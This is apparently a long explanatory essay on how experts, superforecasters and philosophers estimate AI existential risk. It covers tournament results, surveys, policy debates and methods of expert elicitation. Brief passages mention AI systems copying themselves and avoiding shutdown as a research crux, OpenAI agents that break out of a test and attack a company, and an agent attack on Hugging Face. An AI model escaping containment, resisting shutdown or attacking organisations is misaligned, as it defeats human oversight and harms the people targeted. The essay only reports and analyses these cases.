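By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI had progressed much faster than either group expected. Of the four AI questions, three asked about scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), and the fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as systems did in July 2025.

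| Question | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability for what happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the Olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% gets 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

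On each of the four questions, the experts gave what happened two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. However, all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so someone who missed that trend would miss on all four questions. If the results were independent, we could multiply the four likelihood ratios to get about 65, but the true ratio may be closer to 3.

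The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

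The two groups were about equally accurate over all the settled questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked around the third percentile of participants. But individual forecasters, much like Tetlock's political experts, failed to beat rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

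The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. If worried and unworried people make similar forecasts for 2024, they will get similar scores, whichever of them is right about 2100. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI. A correlation based on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but it would rest on four results driven by one trend, which is too little to show much. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether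 the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller, more intensive format. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

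The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world in which AI systems ruled over billions of comfortable people wouldn't count.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |
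| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the five-point drop had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The institute also looked for cruxes, questions to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. The crux expected to bring the sides closest together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

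An invented example shows how a crux can narrow a disagreement. A worried forecaster puts the risk from AI at 20% and gives a certain event a 70% chance. She will raise her risk estimate to 23% if the event happens and lower it to 13% if it doesn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and gives the same event a 10% chance. He will move to 1% if it happens and to zero if it doesn't. The gap between them is now 19.9 points, and it will be 22 points if the event happens and 13 if it doesn't. If we put the event's probability at 40%, halfway between their forecasts, the expected gap is 16.6 points. If both had given the event the same probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 19.9. Good cruxes are therefore hard to find when the two sides expect much the same things in the next few years.

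The groups also differed in what would change their minds. The questions whose answers would most sway the worried participants were mostly about progress in alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power. The economic effects of AI and most advances in its abilities would do little to change either side's views. Sceptics generally gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said demonstrations of dangerous behavior would sway them. OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test and attacked a company, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people the same questions again.

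Over longer periods the two sides were much closer. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. The median forecast that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being within the next thousand years was 30% among sceptics and 40% among the worried. They disagreed mainly about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

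The institute traces much of this disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to show which starting point is the better guide to 2100.

### Forecasts made in 2026

More recent surveys suggest that forecasters have raised their expectations of AI. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters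 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase since April was already more than four-fifths of what experts expected by the end of the year, so their forecast will probably prove too low.

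Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts. They expect AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks in 2028, while experts expect this in 2030. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. An expert who holds both median views therefore sees a 40% chance of it by 2050, which is half of 80%. The definition of AGI is demanding because it requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

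These 2026 answers are forecasts, and most of their outcomes aren't known yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses, because researchers need them to measure calibration.

### Does faster progress mean more danger?

Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its risk, but by how much depends on why their risk estimate was low. We can treat that estimate as the chance that very capable AI arrives within the forecast period, multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if it does. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

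A survey after the XPT tested this more directly by telling participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median was half of what the experts gave without it, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens after AGI exists.

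Rapid AI progress can itself add to the danger, as LEAP's panelists argued. But an Olympiad medal is not evidence that an AI wants power or that people couldn't stop it. Someone who expected systems as capable as today's to have killed many people by now has reason to lower her estimate of the risk.

Superforecasters' poor record on AI progress weakens one argument for their low risk estimates, that they deserve trust on AI because they forecast well in general. It doesn't show that AI experts' higher estimates are right, because the experts also underestimated progress, and nobody has yet tested either group's forecasts about containing a dangerous system.

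### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard such probabilities. They see three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic, and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

Inductive estimates rely on the frequency of similar events, as when an insurer predicts accidents from the records of similar drivers. Tetlock defends this method even for events that look unique. No country had left the euro, for example, but a forecaster judging whether Greece would could look at failed negotiations or at withdrawals from other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think human extinction from AI has far less precedent than a case like Greece's. They argue that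 animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

Deductive estimates come from a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids, although none has struck in recorded history, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. No comparable model exists for AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power AGI would need from the number of computations in a human brain, but that estimate doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI.

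That leaves subjective estimates, in which a forecaster offers her judgement and asks others to trust her record. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "feelings dressed up as numbers" and cite how widely they vary. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while a quarter of superforecasters gave estimates at or very near zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no record could reveal a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. If their questions cover all probabilities evenly, they differ on only one question in a hundred, and on that question the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by at most 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts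 with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

This makes the task look harder than it is, because results on ordinary events hide errors on rare ones. Checking the calibration of the low forecasts directly takes far fewer questions. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of none happening. Researchers could catch a gross exaggeration with a few hundred questions. But accuracy about earthquakes and coups is weak evidence of accuracy about AI, so the lack of precedents is the stronger objection.

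Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is partly political. They think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them more justification than a risk estimate nobody can explain. They favor policies that would be worthwhile across a range of risk estimates. They also think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

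Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute. She cites Metaculus's record on whether Russia would invade Ukraine, another event without an obvious set of precedents. The crowd's probability rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. On February 9, Al Jazeera had run the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". But forecasters could follow the Russian troops gathering at the border, and they learned the outcome within weeks.

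One of Hickman's own examples supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people handle very small probabilities badly. She imagines a person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the power grid, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's estimate. The example also supports Hickman's case for using numbers, since nobody could have found the inconsistency if she had written "very unlikely" each time.

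*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes describing AI risk with two numbers, a lowest and a highest probability, instead of one. If a die has a star on one side and may or may not have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. Reporting only one number would hide how much is unknown. The center argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this kind.

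A different reply, from *Big bang, low bar*, is that when governments must make a choice and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with experts' imprecise and disputed judgements. The article compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it in cold weather. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The argument is persuasive that governments need to make a judgement, but less persuasive about whose estimates they should use. The engineers knew the shuttle's parts and had seen damage from earlier flights, whereas experts on AI extinction have no evidence so close to the event they are predicting.

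A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence is more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor, although its author is very worried about AI. The author compares science to a court that excludes rumors even when they are true. Such strict rules produce findings that people with very different starting beliefs can accept, and the author expects that relaxing them in policy would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI rules. But the rules also make scientists slow. Svante Arrhenius first estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged.

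The author fears that a similar delay over AI could be fatal, and describes how METR has already struggled to keep up. METR ran a randomized trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. Its attempt to study the tools of late 2025 broke down because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI.

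## How much is agreement among philosophers worth?

Anyone who estimates existential risk has to take some position on questions such as whether human extinction would be far worse than the death of 99% of humanity, or whether a comfortable life under AI rule would be a catastrophe. A benchmark result can show that a forecaster was wrong, but no event will answer these questions. Philosophers study them professionally, and if they agreed on the answers, other people could perhaps adopt those answers and argue only about the forecasts.

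### One hundred questions for philosophers

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, about four-fifths of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone got 40 main questions and at least ten of 60 additional ones. Respondents could accept or lean toward one answer, several or none.

| Question | Share who accept or lean toward each answer |
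|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What should you do in Newcomb's problem? | Take both boxes 39%, take one box 31% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% |

Consequentialists judge actions only by their consequences. Deontologists think duties can forbid an action even if it would have the best consequences, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. If exactly one of these theories is right, at most 37% of philosophers accept it, barely more than the third we would expect if each had picked one at random.

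Newcomb's problem is a test case for theories of rational choice. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is almost always right has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Philosophers have argued about the problem for half a century and still disagree about what to do.

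Of the philosophers surveyed, 95% accepted that adult humans are conscious, and only two rejected it. Large majorities also agreed on some practical questions. 82% thought abortion permissible in the first three months of an ordinary pregnancy, and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. But those majorities are well short of the 95% that Vickers requires for a scientific fact.

None of the 100 questions concerned human extinction, the value of future people or the danger of AI. No published survey appears to have asked a broad sample of philosophers how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The closest substitute is the set of reviews of Carlsmith's report, in which four academic philosophers gave widely different estimates.

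### Has philosophy made progress?

An earlier round of the survey, in 2009, found similar divisions. On most major questions, philosophers split somewhere between 50–50 and 70–30, excluding those who were undecided or gave other answers. In 2015 Chalmers used these results to argue that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions of their field, because they haven't converged on any answers at all.

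Chalmers proposes looking at the big questions of the past, because the current big questions in any field may just be the ones nobody has settled yet. Physicists disagree about string theory, for example, but they no longer argue about whether atoms exist, as they did in 1900. Philosophers were arguing about free will at that time and still are.

Chalmers thinks philosophers keep disagreeing because they have no equivalent of data or mathematical proof to force an opponent to give way. Someone who dislikes the conclusion of a philosophical argument can usually reject one of its premises without giving up much else they believe. Both sides may then understand their disagreement better without coming closer to resolving it.

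Optimists reply that philosophers do settle particular questions, although the topics remain. A 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog gives an example from the 1960s, when philosophers wondered how one historical event could cause another. They thought that causes require strict laws and that history has none. Donald Davidson and others then developed accounts in which causes and laws are less closely connected, and the puzzle went away.

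That is real but limited progress. Davidson and the others showed that people can consistently believe in historical causes without believing in strict laws of history, but they didn't show what caused the First World War. Chalmers and the optimists can both be right if philosophers are good at working out which beliefs are consistent with each other but much worse at establishing which ones are true.

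Philosophers also build on each other's work less than scientists do. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes them as highly suspicious of taking other experts' findings for granted, which makes it hard to combine answers to small questions into answers to large ones. This suspicion should also make any agreement they reach more independent, and so stronger evidence, than agreement in a field whose members routinely trust each other. But philosophers still share teachers and reading lists, and they rarely change their minds. Among people who took both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, shifts in opinion were mostly under two percentage points.

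### Does training make moral judgement more reliable?

The largest of those shifts, 5.9 points, was on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In 2020, 63% of philosophers said they would divert it. In a second version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and 56% said they would not push him.

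Philosophers often use reactions to cases like these as evidence for general principles. One such principle is the doctrine of double effect, according to which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect but not as a means. Critics of this method pointed to experiments in which irrelevant details changed people's reactions. Until the early 2010s almost all the participants in those experiments were laypeople, so philosophers could answer that trained judgement is more reliable. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls this reply the expertise defense.

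Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of hypothetical moral scenarios affects how professional philosophers and two comparison groups judge them. Some scenarios involved trolleys, and others had a similar structure but took place on a motorboat, in a hospital or in a burning building. People tend to judge diverting a trolley more harshly if they have first read about pushing a man in front of it. The order has no bearing on whether either action is wrong, so a reliable judge should ignore it, but it affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards, so a philosopher might accept the doctrine of double effect partly because of which scenario came first.

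A second experiment gave philosophers a better chance to do well. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) used the trolley problem again, along with a version of a puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the original puzzle, participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. One group reads that the certain option will save 200 people, and another reads that 400 people will die. Both wordings describe the same outcome, but people tend to prefer the certain option when they read the first and the gamble when they read the second.

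Professional philosophers were no less susceptible to order and wording than academics from other fields. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case didn't reduce these effects. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issues.

Other studies give more mixed results, but they still don't establish the defense. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the defense requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. They varied whether a story was about "you" or someone else, and found that this shifted philosophers' and other people's judgments in opposite directions, so philosophers' intuitions were different but not clearly better. In the study behind the Daily Nous post, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. The ethicists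 showed some of them, but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

These experiments measure quick reactions to a questionnaire. A philosopher who writes a book about human extinction spends years on it and has to answer colleagues' objections, which may remove many errors. An order effect that changes some people's answers also doesn't show that most answers are wrong. But the experiments remove one reason for deference. If a philosopher's argument rests on her intuition about a case, her training is weak evidence that the intuition is correct.

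### Valid steps and true premises

Philosophers also practise checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises, a skill that these experiments didn't measure. Thorstad did this when he separated three claims that people had conflated under the name of instrumental convergence. Readers don't have to take such work on trust, because a single counterexample shows that a step is invalid, and anyone can check one. Philosophers therefore get clear feedback on validity, which they lack on values.

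An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. A reader who knows that an argument is valid can work out a minimum probability for its conclusion:

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − (sum of the probabilities that each premise is false)

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. If a reader is 90% sure of each of two premises, she should be at least 80% sure of the conclusion. If she is 60% sure of each, the minimum is only 20%, and at 50% it is zero. If philosophers agree that the argument is valid, she can do this calculation, but she still needs probabilities for the premises from somewhere else.

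### Taking someone's word on values

Could she get those probabilities from philosophers as well? If a chemist tells her that a solvent is poisonous, it's sensible to believe him. But many people would find it strange if she knew all the relevant facts about farming and animals, and believed that eating meat is wrong only because a philosopher told her so. Sarah McGrath calls this pure moral deference, which means relying on someone else for the moral judgement alone and not for any of the facts behind it. Its strangeness is puzzling if there are moral facts, as 62% of philosophers in the 2020 survey thought, because some people presumably know those facts better than others.

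Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers can be moral experts because they have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and have time to collect information and think. He concluded that they should reach well-founded moral conclusions more often than people without these advantages.

McGrath is doubtful because we can't check whether a philosopher is reliable about morality. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we can compare a philosopher's verdicts with the moral truth only by relying on moral judgements, our own or someone else's. We would end up trusting the philosophers who already agree with us, and we wouldn't know whom to ask on the questions where we most need help.

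Another explanation, from Alison Hills, is that we want to understand why an action is wrong as well as know that it is. Someone who accepts a moral view only because a philosopher holds it can't explain it to the people it affects or apply it to a new case. So a government that restricted AI because most philosophers considered extinction uniquely bad would owe citizens the philosophers' reasons, which citizens could then judge for themselves.

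Singer's argument is most convincing about the skills he lists, mainly reasoning skills. It is less convincing about judging premises, where the order effects suggest that philosophers have no large advantage. A sensible compromise is to treat a philosopher's considered view as a reason to look at her argument, and then to base one's own view mostly on that argument.

### Extinction and tiny probabilities

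In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

How bad human extinction is depends on whose lives count. If one war kills 7.92 billion of the world's eight billion people, and a second war kills the remaining 80 million, the second is about 1% as bad as the first when only people alive today matter. If the loss of a trillion future lives counts as much as a trillion deaths, the second war is about 126 times as bad. Learning more about AI won't change which calculation is right.

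Philosophers can agree that extinction would be uniquely bad *if* it is good to create happy people and the future would contain enormous numbers of them. They disagree about whether it is good to create happy people, and some expect the future to be bad. So a reader can accept this conditional claim from philosophers with some confidence, but she will have to decide for herself whether the conditions hold, or stay uncertain.

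Philosophers have an unusually clear result on a similar problem, how to act on very small probabilities. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas ask us to imagine someone who is certain to receive something good. We offer to swap it for a prize that is vastly better but 1% less likely. She accepts, and we make the same kind of offer again. After about 1,400 swaps, her chance of getting anything is below one in a million.

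If every swap is an improvement, she should prefer a nearly hopeless gamble to a certain benefit. If one of the swaps isn't an improvement, she has to turn down a slightly smaller chance of a prize that could be as large as we like. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. All three options look bad, and philosophers disagree about which to choose, but anyone can follow the steps and see that there isn't a comfortable fourth option.

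This puzzle matters less than it may seem for the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, since people insure against much smaller risks without any special theory. It becomes important for someone who puts the risk at one in a million, or for a donor whose gift would lower a larger risk by one in a million.

### Could an AI system be conscious?

Whether future AI systems will be conscious is another mixed question, because the answer depends on what engineers will build and on what consciousness is. Survey teams have asked philosophers about this, but not about AI risk.

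In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 3.4% of the philosophers surveyed thought that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82.4% rejected this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites these figures as part of the "current balance of expert opinion", but the survey took place two years before ChatGPT came out. The 39% who expected some future system to be conscious are more relevant now.

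In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they would exist by 2034, and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100, so expertise in AI made little difference to the typical answer.

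The public's answers also seem to depend heavily on the question. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* reports a different survey of 1,202 Americans, in which 45% said it was impossible for future AI to become conscious and only 23% said it was possible. People who think something is impossible should give it a probability of zero, so this result is hard to reconcile with a median of 60%. The samples and definitions differed, but asking for a percentage may again have led people to give numbers they didn't have in mind.

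Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed a smaller and more specialized group. In February and March 2025, 67 people estimated when someone would create a digital mind, defined as a computer system with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, and a 20% chance that one would be created by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100. Participants also predicted their own group's median answer for 2040.

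| Group | People | Median chance by 2040 | Average prediction of the group's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 35% | 33% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 15% | 30% |

Philosophers and other academics gave lower estimates than the AI specialists, but with about 20 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI specialists thought their colleagues were much more sceptical than the specialists who took part. One possible reason is that people who expect digital minds soon were more likely to take part. Caviola and Saad warn about this themselves, and most participants had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism. The 35% in the table isn't comparable with the 39% from the PhilPapers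 Survey, because the first is a probability and the second is a share of respondents.

These forecasts include an estimate of existential risk. The obstacle participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe that prevents anyone from creating digital minds. Someone who is 90% sure that digital minds will exist by 2100 if civilization survives, but sees a 30% chance that it won't survive long enough, should answer 63%.

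*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) shows how much the philosophical part can matter. It applies a statistical model to current language models under two invented expert readings of the evidence. The resulting probability of consciousness is 39.7% under one reading and 0.5% under the other. The paper traces such disagreement largely to different views about which level of description matters, and not only about what the systems can do.

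Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who studies animal minds, thinks consciousness needs a nervous system with a particular kind of large-scale rhythmic activity. Nautilus asked him in *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026) whether the attack on Hugging Face had changed his view, and he said the two subjects were "very separate". But the agents involved in the attack might be important evidence to someone who thinks intelligence beyond a certain level is enough for consciousness.

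Lucius Caviola, a social scientist, says in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that he usually defers to his survey's results instead of giving his own estimate. That's a modest position for someone who isn't an expert on consciousness. But if participants in the next survey do the same, their answers will partly repeat the last survey's results.

### Asking philosophers what they can answer

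The Digital Consciousness Model separates questions about what an AI system is like from questions about what consciousness is. According to *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), six experts answered questions about every indicator of consciousness in the language models of 2024, and ten more answered some of them. The team ran the model separately for several philosophical stances on what consciousness is, starting from an average probability of one in six. Readers can look up the result for the stance they find most plausible, and experts who reject that stance can still contribute accurate descriptions of the system.

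Philosophers can also improve a question before anyone answers it. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants pointed out that "possible in principle" could mean possible under the actual laws of nature or merely free of contradiction. Others thought the question had no true answer or rested on a confused concept. If most philosophers agree that a question has two meanings, a survey team can ask both versions and see whether the answers differ. This kind of agreement is useful even when the philosophers disagree about the answer to each version.

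A survey of philosophers on AI risk could use the same approach, starting with Carlsmith's six premises. Philosophers could say whether the conclusion follows from them, which terms have more than one meaning, and which premises depend on value judgements. If 90% of them found the same gap in the argument, that would be strong evidence of a gap, and readers could check it for themselves. The same level of agreement on an overall risk of 5% would be much harder to interpret.

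## How should a reader combine the estimates and act on them?

Researchers in other fields also have to make estimates before they have enough data. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviews ways of combining experts' forecasts when data are too sparse, or change too quickly, for a statistical model to be accurate. The nuclear industry needed such methods early, and in 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had questioned experts and opened the process to scientific review (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). The experts disagreed widely, so the commission had to work out how to check their opinions and combine them.

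### Testing the experts first

In structured expert judgement, analysts follow a formal procedure to collect, check and combine experts' probabilities where data are scarce. Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the best-known version in 1988. It has five steps:

1. Analysts write the target questions, which nobody can answer yet, and usually about ten test questions from the same field. They know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.
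2. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, 50% that it is below the middle one and 95% that it is below the high one.
3. Analysts score her calibration on the test questions. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.
4. They also score how informative she is. If she is estimating what share of a population has met some hazard, a range of 5% to 10% is more useful than one of 3% to 90%.
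5. They multiply the two scores to get her weight, and give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. Then they take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for the target questions.

An expert who gives ten 90% ranges should expect the truth to fall outside one of them. A well-calibrated expert would miss three or more about 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more 0.2%. The full calibration score also uses the middle values. Calibration scores in one study can differ by a factor of millions, while informativeness usually differs by a factor of about three, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

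Most experts do badly on calibration tests. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that 87 of 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, a common threshold in statistics. Colleagues couldn't reliably tell which experts did well. In a review of six panels, experts' ratings of each other matched experience and publication records but not performance on the test questions.

Colson and Cooke report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights gave better results than equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favors the weighted version. It would be fairer to judge the weights on the target questions, but waiting for those answers is rarely possible.

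### Eight experts on melting ice

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues applied Cooke's method to the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. Satellites had observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years, and models still handled some processes poorly. The team held two-day workshops in Washington and near London with 22 experts, who discussed the questions and then spent six to eight hours answering them privately.

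The experts assumed either 2°C or 5°C of warming by 2100. This kept their judgements about ice separate from judgements about how much the planet will warm. They also estimated how closely different processes were linked. For example, they judged whether extreme ice discharge from Greenland into the sea would make extreme meltwater runoff more likely. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

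The team counted the estimates of the eight experts who did well enough on the 16 test questions. A stricter cut-off would have left only two experts, and the team chose the looser one to represent more views. With 2°C of warming, the median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 26 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. With 5°C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. After adding other causes of sea-level rise, the team advised planners to consider scenarios of more than two meters.

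The experts disagreed about the main cause of recent ice loss in West Antarctica. Seven favored natural variability, seven favored outside causes such as warming, and eight gave the two equal weight. Their ranges were also wider than in a similar study six years earlier, although the models had improved. Planners could still use the results, because the ranges showed how much was unknown.

### Can anyone test experts on extinction?

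*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) distinguishes topics that experts know enough about to make informed predictions from those they don't. Colson and Cooke cite Morgan's warning that there may be no predictive expertise where an outcome depends heavily on behavior. An AI catastrophe would depend on the behavior of companies, governments and future AI systems. Morgan adds in the slides for a talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, that asking experts is not a cheap alternative to doing the science.

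Surveys of AI risk already use several of the steps in the ice-sheet study:

| Step | Ice-sheet study | AI risk surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Set a measurable outcome and a scenario | Yes | LEAP does both. AI Impacts' general question does neither. |
| Have experts compare their reasoning before they give final answers | Yes | The MIT Delphi study and the 2022 tournament did. AI Impacts does not. |
| Ask for a range | Yes | AI Impacts asks for three points on dates, but one percentage on extinction. |
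| Score experts on test questions | 16 questions | The tournament scored short-range forecasts, few of them about AI. |
| Weight experts by their scores | Eight experts counted | No large survey does this for extinction. |

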